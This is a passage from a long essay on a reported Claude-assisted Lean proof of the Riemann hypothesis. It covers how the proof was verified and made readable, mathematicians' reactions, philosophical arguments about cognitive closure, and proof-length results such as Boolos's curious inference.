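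Alpöge was open about how much of this he does not understand. He had started from a simplified problem that already contained two useful ideas and had guided the work to the right analogous situation, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and had little command of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, one of the theories it relies on. Claude compiled his timeline of the discovery, and he said that for the parts in which Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a machine-written summary that might make no sense. On those parts he is a little like Pritchard's boy who has heard that faulty wiring caused the fire, although he knows far more of the background.

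He also explained in his statement that there was no paper because a written version would have been an "unreadable travesty". In a footnote, he added that he had amused himself by producing one of more than 250,000 pages, a number that many news reports repeated. HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, a repost from WIRED Japan, reports that on 23 November Alpöge called the figure a joke and said he finds absurdly large numbers funny. He also conceded that the Lean proof contained a lot of obvious rubbish, but pointed out that it compiles. He later apologised for the joke, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). There is therefore no reliable figure for the length of a complete written version.

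### What the checkers established

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI produces. The checks that followed Alpöge's release answered all four.

| Buzzard's question | What people did |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | Compared it with the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics |
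| Does the code compile? | Compiled all 175,187 files |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Ran comparison programs and listed every axiom used |
| Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel? | Checked the proof with several kernels written separately |

The first question matters because a computer can only prove the statement it is given. Mathlib's version is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on this statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before there was a proof of it, so nobody wrote it to suit Alpöge's argument.

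A true statement can still mislead if its terms have been redefined. If someone redefined the zeta function to always equal 1, for example, it would have no zeros, and the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true. The comparison programs rule this out by confirming that every definition in the statement is Mathlib's own. The list of axioms shows that all the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody assumed the hypothesis, or something equivalent to it, along the way.

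The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks each step of a proof. It has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but a bug in one kernel is unlikely to occur in another written in a different programming language. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several kernels. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), one, nanoda, accepted the proof in under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in a little over three. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that con-leche and one other checker have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

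On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis are correct, which leaves almost no reasonable doubt about them. They had not certified the generalized hypothesis by 26 November, according to Naru News. The main evidence for it comes from individual mathematicians such as Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who checked all five of Alpöge's theorems.

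The certificate also doesn't indicate which of the 17 million lines matter, which ideas are new or where else they might work. Alpöge can supply some of this "penumbra", as Tao calls it, because he chose the direction and remembers some of the confusion, but he can't supply it for the steps Claude found without him, which are the ones he most admires.

### Using a theorem that nobody can explain

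Mathematicians can already use the result without understanding its proof. Over many decades they have proved theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized version. RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?* quotes James McKee of Royal Holloway as saying that many of these theorems now hold without that assumption.

One consequence concerns a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. The test checks whether a number n is composite by doing a quick calculation with each of a series of smaller numbers. Eric Bach later showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the test only needs the numbers up to 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 calculations. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, a number that passes them all is certainly prime. This changes little in practice, because since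 2002 mathematicians have had another efficient test that doesn't assume the hypothesis.

For example, one theorem in *On the number of elite primes* relies on an estimate for the number of primes up to x with a given remainder, with an error of at most a constant times √x log x. The paper's Lean code assumes this estimate instead of proving it. The estimate follows from Alpöge's result by standard arguments, so somebody could now replace the assumption with a proof without knowing anything about theta lifts.

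Users still have to know exactly which version is proved. In 1967 Christopher Hooley assumed a form of the Riemann hypothesis to prove a conjecture of Emil Artin's. The conjecture implies, among other things, that for infinitely many primes p, the decimal expansion of 1/p takes the full p − 1 digits to repeat, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does. But Hooley's assumption was about functions attached to larger number systems, which Alpöge's five theorems don't cover. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced an extension to some of these functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the extension's Lean proof compiles but assumes three published theorems, and that people still have to confirm that the code states them correctly. The extension deals with "totally real" and "CM" number systems, and most of the systems Hooley needed are neither.

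This benefit is much larger for the Riemann hypothesis than for Navier–Stokes, because far fewer results depended on a proof of blowup. According to Live Science, OpenAI's proof has little value to mathematicians if they can't understand it or find anything useful in it. That view is fairly reasonable for an isolated yes-or-no answer, but it would be wrong for a statement that so many other theorems depend on.

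### Attempts to read the Riemann proof

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original 17 million. They also posted a more readable edition, about four times as long as the short one. Both passed independent checks. Most of the original was evidently repetition or detours, so its length didn't show how many ideas the proof contains.

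Rubinstein has gone furthest in describing those ideas. He used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide, publishing a 164-page version the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it a work in progress. The guide shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from the published literature. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. Readers who want to know why these hypotheses are true still have to read the Lean code.

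Despite this gap, the guide gives readers a sense of the plan. Root.cz describes one of the plan's central ideas as a conflict between divisibility and size. The proof constructs objects that are divisible by very high powers but cannot be large. In the simplest case, a non-negative whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 must be zero. Stepanov's argument is similar, but it uses repeated zeros instead of high divisibility and limited degree instead of limited size. Someone who has seen this comparison can say what the theta lifts are for, although not why a chain of them achieves it. Wolfram could say less than that about the 307 steps of his proof.

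On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) presents the note as the logical heart of the discovery. Holtz evaluates a sum related to the primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She weights the value at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power. She proves that if the resulting average stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

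We can see roughly why such a limit would be enough. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.6, the count of primes would swing above and below its estimate by amounts that grow like x to the power 0.6. Even if those swings were small at first, they would eventually exceed any limit that grows like √x, or x to the power 0.5. But number theorists have known for more than a century that the hypothesis is equivalent to limits of this general kind. The new difficulty was proving that one of them holds, and Holtz acknowledges that she leaves this to the Lean proof. Her note clearly explains why the inequality matters but not why it is true, so "the logical heart" is too generous a description.

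Others have tried to translate the whole proof. One project has published a written version of 1,687 pages, and Bartosz Naskręcki has prepared one of 1,155. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London had estimated that mathematicians working together could reduce the proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and perhaps fewer than 1,000. Within a fortnight, the page counts were nearly down to his lower figure. But AI did much of the writing, and nobody had independently reviewed either version in full. Torres observed that Alpöge's release had avoided the mismatch found in the Navier–Stokes proof because it had no written argument that could differ from the code. The new versions bring the problem back, because a page that a model wrote to explain a passage of Lean may describe a different argument, or one that doesn't work, and checking the Lean code would not expose the error.

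People can guard against this by doing some of the mathematics themselves, as a smaller case from the same year shows. In the summer, Claude made an earlier attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, trying more than 600 approaches. It failed but made progress on a related problem. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine tried to read Claude's paper in August and gave up after two hours because it was too complicated, according to Superinteressante. He later confirmed the progress by a different and more intuitive method, then obtained new results about how primes are distributed. Lamzouri learned from the machine mainly that a better result was possible and roughly what it was. He found the explanation himself and extended the result, which is the most demanding test of understanding. But he was working on a single paper in his own speciality. Tao's first impression was that the Riemann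 proof draws on the full power of modern work in arithmetic geometry and in the Langlands programme, a network of links between distant areas of mathematics. Few people know enough of both to do for it what Lamzouri did.

### What mathematicians made of it

Some number theorists were dismissive or angry. Maksym Radziwiłł, who had condensed the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis into half a page, said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these reactions from several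 newspapers and journals.

Radziwiłł was right about the Lean code, since a person who cannot read it learns nothing from it. His remark applies less well to the next two weeks, when other people used the code to produce an outline of the argument. Granville's and Conrad's criticism is about what an author owes readers. If Alpöge had waited until he understood everything, his account might well have been better, but Rubinstein, Sernau and Holtz, some of whom know things he doesn't, would have started later.

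Other mathematicians put more weight on certainty. Sutherland called the result "an historic moment", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher there, claims to prove the generalized hypothesis without using AI. Conrad had already spent months examining the manuscript, but according to Torres, readers with AI models took only hours to report problems in it to Vakil. Mathematicians therefore had far better grounds to trust the Lean-certified proof, which nobody had read, than Masullo's, which an expert had studied for months.

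Certainty arguably mattered less here than usual because, as McKee pointed out, most mathematicians already believed both hypotheses. Few of them changed their minds about the primes, but they no longer had to treat the hypotheses as assumptions.

Some hope that an explanation will follow, though most of them expect it to take a while. Aaronson expects the distillation to take years. Alpöge's intuition was that others would simplify the proof massively, perhaps immediately, and Sernau's version partly bears him out, at least in length. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said a correct proof that people understood would complete a dictionary between areas of mathematics that are only partly connected, "something like a Rosetta Stone". James Maynard, a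 Fields Medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. He thought it could rank among the greatest in mathematics once people understand it properly.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether Alpöge can have the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from before AI. They require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. Posting Lean files on a personal website hardly meets the publication requirement, so the two-year wait has probably not begun.

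## Whether some ideas are beyond every human mind

Most of the mathematicians who hope for an explanation of the Riemann proof assume that one exists and that people will be able to follow it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto had already considered that this might not be so. According to HeadTopics, an interviewer asked him and many others, before Alpöge's announcement, how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had checked but nobody could understand. Litt said people might not understand such a proof because it was badly explained, or because it was too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime. He thought many mathematicians would try to decipher a badly explained proof, with help from AI. He thought a proof too complex to read would make them surer of a conjecture they already believed, but would hardly change their working lives.

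A bad explanation can keep an expert from understanding an idea for a while, but there is no reason to think this kind of failure is permanent. aifails' *Even more on AI and math* describes a machine's solution to one of the writer's own open problems. The solution looked well written, but it introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition, and the writer thought it would be easier to prove the result independently. Knowing which answer was correct did help.

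Litt's other case is harder to judge. Someone who read one symbol a second, day and night, would get through about 2.5 billion symbols in 80 years. No one could finish a longer proof, but people may still be able to understand the theorem, because it may have a shorter proof. The Riemann proof lost more than 99 per cent of its length in five days. A failure would be permanent only if there were no readable proof, or if people could not form the concepts it uses. Logicians have studied how short proofs can be, while philosophers have mostly argued about the concepts.

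### Minds with built-in limits

Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure". A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it, as a dog presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that the obstacle has to lie in the mind itself. Our inability to observe anything beyond the visible universe is not an example of closure, because greater intelligence would not help, and neither is a question that people never get round to answering.

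McGinn's main example is how a brain produces consciousness. He thinks there is a perfectly natural explanation, and that the problem need not be harder in itself than others scientists have solved. A different kind of mind might find the answer easy. But people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws that combine the parts, and he doesn't think this method can explain consciousness as a product of brain components.

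Jerry Fodor argued that every finite mind has built-in structure that restricts the thoughts it can have. His argument applies to machines as much as to people. Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people have not yet solved but could, from mysteries, which they will never solve. He considers it a truism of biology that human abilities have limits. A rat, for example, can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction.

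These arguments make it plausible that there are limits, but we can't tell from them where the limits are. We can recognize the rat's limit because we have the concept it lacks. If people lack a concept in the same way, they can't identify what they are missing.

Thomas Nagel made the comparison with other minds more directly in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and cannot learn general relativity or Gödel's theorem. Nagel argued that if everyone were like that, those things would still be true, but nobody could understand them. There could also be beings who understand things we cannot, just as we understand things those people cannot. This seems a good argument that the idea of an incomprehensible truth makes sense. It is weaker evidence that some truths are incomprehensible to us, because adults who can write, calculate and define new terms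 may have already passed the last important threshold for understanding.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. Part of his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) comes from the theory of computation. A universal computer can run any other computer's programs if it has enough time and memory, and a person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following the instructions one at a time. Deutsch concludes that a superhuman mind could be faster or have more memory, but that people can make up for both with tools. He thinks believing in a further, qualitative barrier is much like believing in the supernatural.

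A good reply to Fodor is that a universal computer also has a fixed and finite structure, so such a structure doesn't by itself restrict which programs a mind can run.

But someone can run a program without understanding what it does. Suppose a person evaluates one chess position by doing the calculations in AlphaZero's network by hand. This takes roughly 1.5 billion multiplications, so at one a second without rest she would need more than 45 years. She would understand every multiplication and end up with AlphaZero's move probabilities, but she still couldn't say why the most probable move, say bishop to g5, is a good one. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with an imaginary man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read.

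Deutsch can reply that understanding means creating an explanation of one's own, and that people can do this for anything explicable, but the theory of computation does not support this further claim. It guarantees that a person can carry out the steps, but not that she can turn them into something she can explain and apply to new cases. More memory may not help either. She can store a thousand facts on paper, but if an explanation depends on all of them at once and she cannot group them, she can look up each fact and still not see how they fit together.

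History also supports Deutsch's view. People whose ancestors evolved to find food and avoid predators have explained why stars shine, which would be hard to explain if human understanding were very narrowly limited. But this evidence is biased in his favor, because the historical record leaves out any ideas that nobody could conceive.

### Whether an idea could resist all translation

Donald Davidson questioned whether it makes sense to speak of concepts wholly unlike our own. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he concluded that we can make no sense of a language that is largely true but completely untranslatable. He asked what reason anyone could have for saying that a creature has a language we cannot translate at all. One possible reason is that its sentences fit the facts, which amounts to calling them true. But we understand truth in another language through statements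 such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white," and making such a statement requires a translation.

He also considered languages that we can translate only in part. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. We can usually explain any remaining disagreement by different beliefs just as well as by different concepts.

Nagel replied that a philosopher among the people in his example could use the same argument to "prove" that nothing was beyond them, and we can see that he would be wrong.

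Davidson's argument also has little bearing on most machine-found ideas, because hardly any of them are completely untranslatable. People invented the game AlphaZero plays and designed the Lean language. But someone can translate a line of Lean into English word by word and still have no idea what it is for. Nor is our failure to translate an idea today good evidence that humans can never understand it. Seventeenth-century English had no word for a gene or an electron, and later speakers learned these concepts along with the words.

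### Tools and other people

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses being unable to find the true theory of something with having the theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. His evidence is mostly that thinking about consciousness bewilders people, but quantum mechanics is bewildering too, and physicists still found a theory that makes extremely accurate predictions.

This is a strong objection if McGinn is claiming that nobody will ever find the theory. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to understand the theory, because Vlerick and Boudry accept that people could possess a true theory they can never grasp. How bad that would be depends on what "grasp" means. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, which mathematicians can describe exactly but probably can't picture.

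They can still understand a good deal about it. A tesseract has 16 corners, and four edges meet at each corner. Since every edge has two ends, there are

16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges.

Someone who has seen this can work out that the five-dimensional version, with 32 corners and five edges at each, has 80 edges. She understands why these numbers are correct, even though she can't picture either shape. Being unable to picture something is therefore a much smaller loss than being unable to reason about it.

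Boudry and colleagues add that McGinn and his allies consider only a single unaided brain. People can't sense ultraviolet light or gravitational waves, but they have built instruments that detect both. Writing and mathematics extend thought in a similar way, and scientists also rely on each other. Probably no one person understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues think the scientific community does. They expect any limit to appear gradually, as progress requires more resources. They challenge the pessimists to show that no possible combination of tools and people could bring a solution closer.

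That challenge is unfair, since nobody could survey every possible combination. The optimists can't show that a suitable one always exists either. But anyone who claims that a particular mystery is permanent bears part of the burden of proof.

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told the same interviewer as Litt that researchers could divide an incomprehensible proof into parts and study them separately. They would collectively understand the whole argument only if some of them could also say what each part contributes and what would go wrong without it. If one of their "tools" is an AI system that supplies the explanation whenever anyone asks, they may be like Beisbart's partygoer, who trusts that Berta knows the address.

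### How a stronger system shortens proofs

Kurt Gödel stated a result in 1936 that gives the optimists some support. First-order arithmetic is a system for proving statements about numbers. Second-order arithmetic can also express statements about all sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic about sets of those sets, and so on. Gödel's result is that moving up one level shortens some proofs enormously. Take any computable function g, however fast it grows. There is a theorem, provable at both levels, for which

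shortest proof at the lower level > g(shortest proof at the higher level),

if we measure length by the number of steps. Suppose that g(k) is 2ᵏ and the higher proof takes 100 steps. The lower one then takes more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about a million million million million million.

Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, notes that Gödel never gave a proof. Other logicians proved versions of the result, for example by counting symbols instead of steps. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for steps in ordinary arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication.

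A stronger system has unmanageably long proofs of its own. For any of the usual systems T, the sentence "T has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols or fewer" is short even when n is enormous, as long as n has a short definition. But Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that its proofs in T must have at least nᵉ symbols, where e is a fixed number above zero. A stronger system may have a short proof of the sentence, but a similar sentence about that system raises the same problem.

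Humans can understand these sentences, however. Anyone confident that T is consistent can see at once that it has no short proof of a contradiction. Logicians found the examples by reasoning about T from outside it. If people could not grasp some truth from any standpoint available to them, it is hard to see how they could recognise it.

### Boolos's curious inference

In 1987 the logician George Boolos published an example that one can work through on paper, which Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, has turned into fourteen short lemmas. It concerns a function f of two whole numbers:

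f(n, 1) = 2,

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2,

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)).

Two more premises are that the number 1 has some property D, and that if x has D, so does x + 1. Boolos's conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D.

This seems obvious, since f(5, 5) is a whole number and the last two premises cover every whole number, but the function grows extremely fast.

| n | f(n, 1) | f(n, 2) | f(n, 3) | f(n, 4) |
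|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a stack of 65,536 twos |

A stack of three twos is 2 to the power 2², or 16. A stack of five is a number with 19,729 digits. The entry for f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

A first-order proof can refer to all the objects in question but not to all sets of them. The straightforward first-order proof starts with 1 and shows that 2 has property D, then 3, then 4, until it reaches f(5, 5). Boolos proved that every proof of this result in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, so nobody could ever write one out. Lemmas don't solve the problem because the one needed is about all properties, and *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out that first-order logic cannot express it.

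If we allow sets, the proof takes about a page. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. N contains 1, and adding 1 to a member always gives another member, so 5 is in N. The things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D. It remains to show that f(5, 5) is in N.

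The first row of the table begins with 2, which is in N, and each later entry is 2 more than the one before, so the whole row is in N. Now suppose that all of row n is in N. Row n + 1 also begins with 2. By the third equation, each later entry in row n + 1 is the entry of row n at the position given by the previous entry in row n + 1. That position is in N, so the new entry is too. Every row is therefore in N, including the fifth, so f(5, 5) has property D.

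Nobody has to calculate f(5, 5). A reader who has understood the argument can see that f(7, 9) has property D too. She can also see that the argument would fail if each entry in the first row were half the previous one, because the row would then contain ½, and adding ones to 1 never gives ½.

Almost all the difficulty of Boolos's problem lies in finding the right concept. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to several theorem provers that can reason about sets and properties. None could solve it unaided. When people supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and the other of what it means for f(x, y) to belong to every such set, the programs found the lemmas and the proof themselves.

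Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives a similar everyday example in which 100 people each live in one of 99 houses. Anyone can see that at least two must share a house, but he estimates that a first-order proof without numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols. Reading it at one symbol a second would take over three years. Boolos concluded that people can't be recognising such facts by anything like first-order steps. A proof's length in a basic language is therefore a poor measure of how hard the result is for a person to understand.

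A new abstraction can thus make an unreachable argument accessible, but such an abstraction is not guaranteed to exist. Boolos chose a problem that he knew had a short proof. Any one system has infinitely many theorems but only finitely many proofs short enough for a person to read, so most of its theorems have no readable proof in that system. Many of these theorems are too long even to state, and hardly any would interest a mathematician, but some interesting results may be among them. Nobody knows whether there is a helpful abstraction for Wolfram's axiom. In the interviews, Terence Tao observes that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof, half a century after Appel and Haken proved it.

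Even if the abstraction exists, people have to be able to learn it. The idea of an inductive set is easy to teach now, although Gottlob Frege and Richard Dedekind worked it out only in the late nineteenth century. If Chris Olah's conjecture is right, more capable models could use much less familiar abstractions.

### Interpreting work that people cannot do

Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a position between permanent closure and universal understanding in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature*. The story takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now make the discoveries and share them by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains cannot use. Human scientists have turned to interpreting the metahumans' work. Some decipher cryptic translations of metahuman papers, some take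 apart metahuman devices to learn the physics behind them, and others monitor metahuman laboratories from a distance.

They make progress. Recent experiments have confirmed one scientist's reading of metahuman papers on genetics. But those papers are a decade old, and even the most brilliant humans cannot follow the latest findings.

Critics in the story call this a waste of time, like Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could get steel tools from Europeans. The editorial answers that humans may notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment to gradually raise an ordinary adult's mind to the metahuman level. Metahumans might never think of looking for one, because they don't need it. McGinn's definition of closure allows for such a treatment, since it applies to a type of mind and doesn't rule out that a person could acquire a different type.
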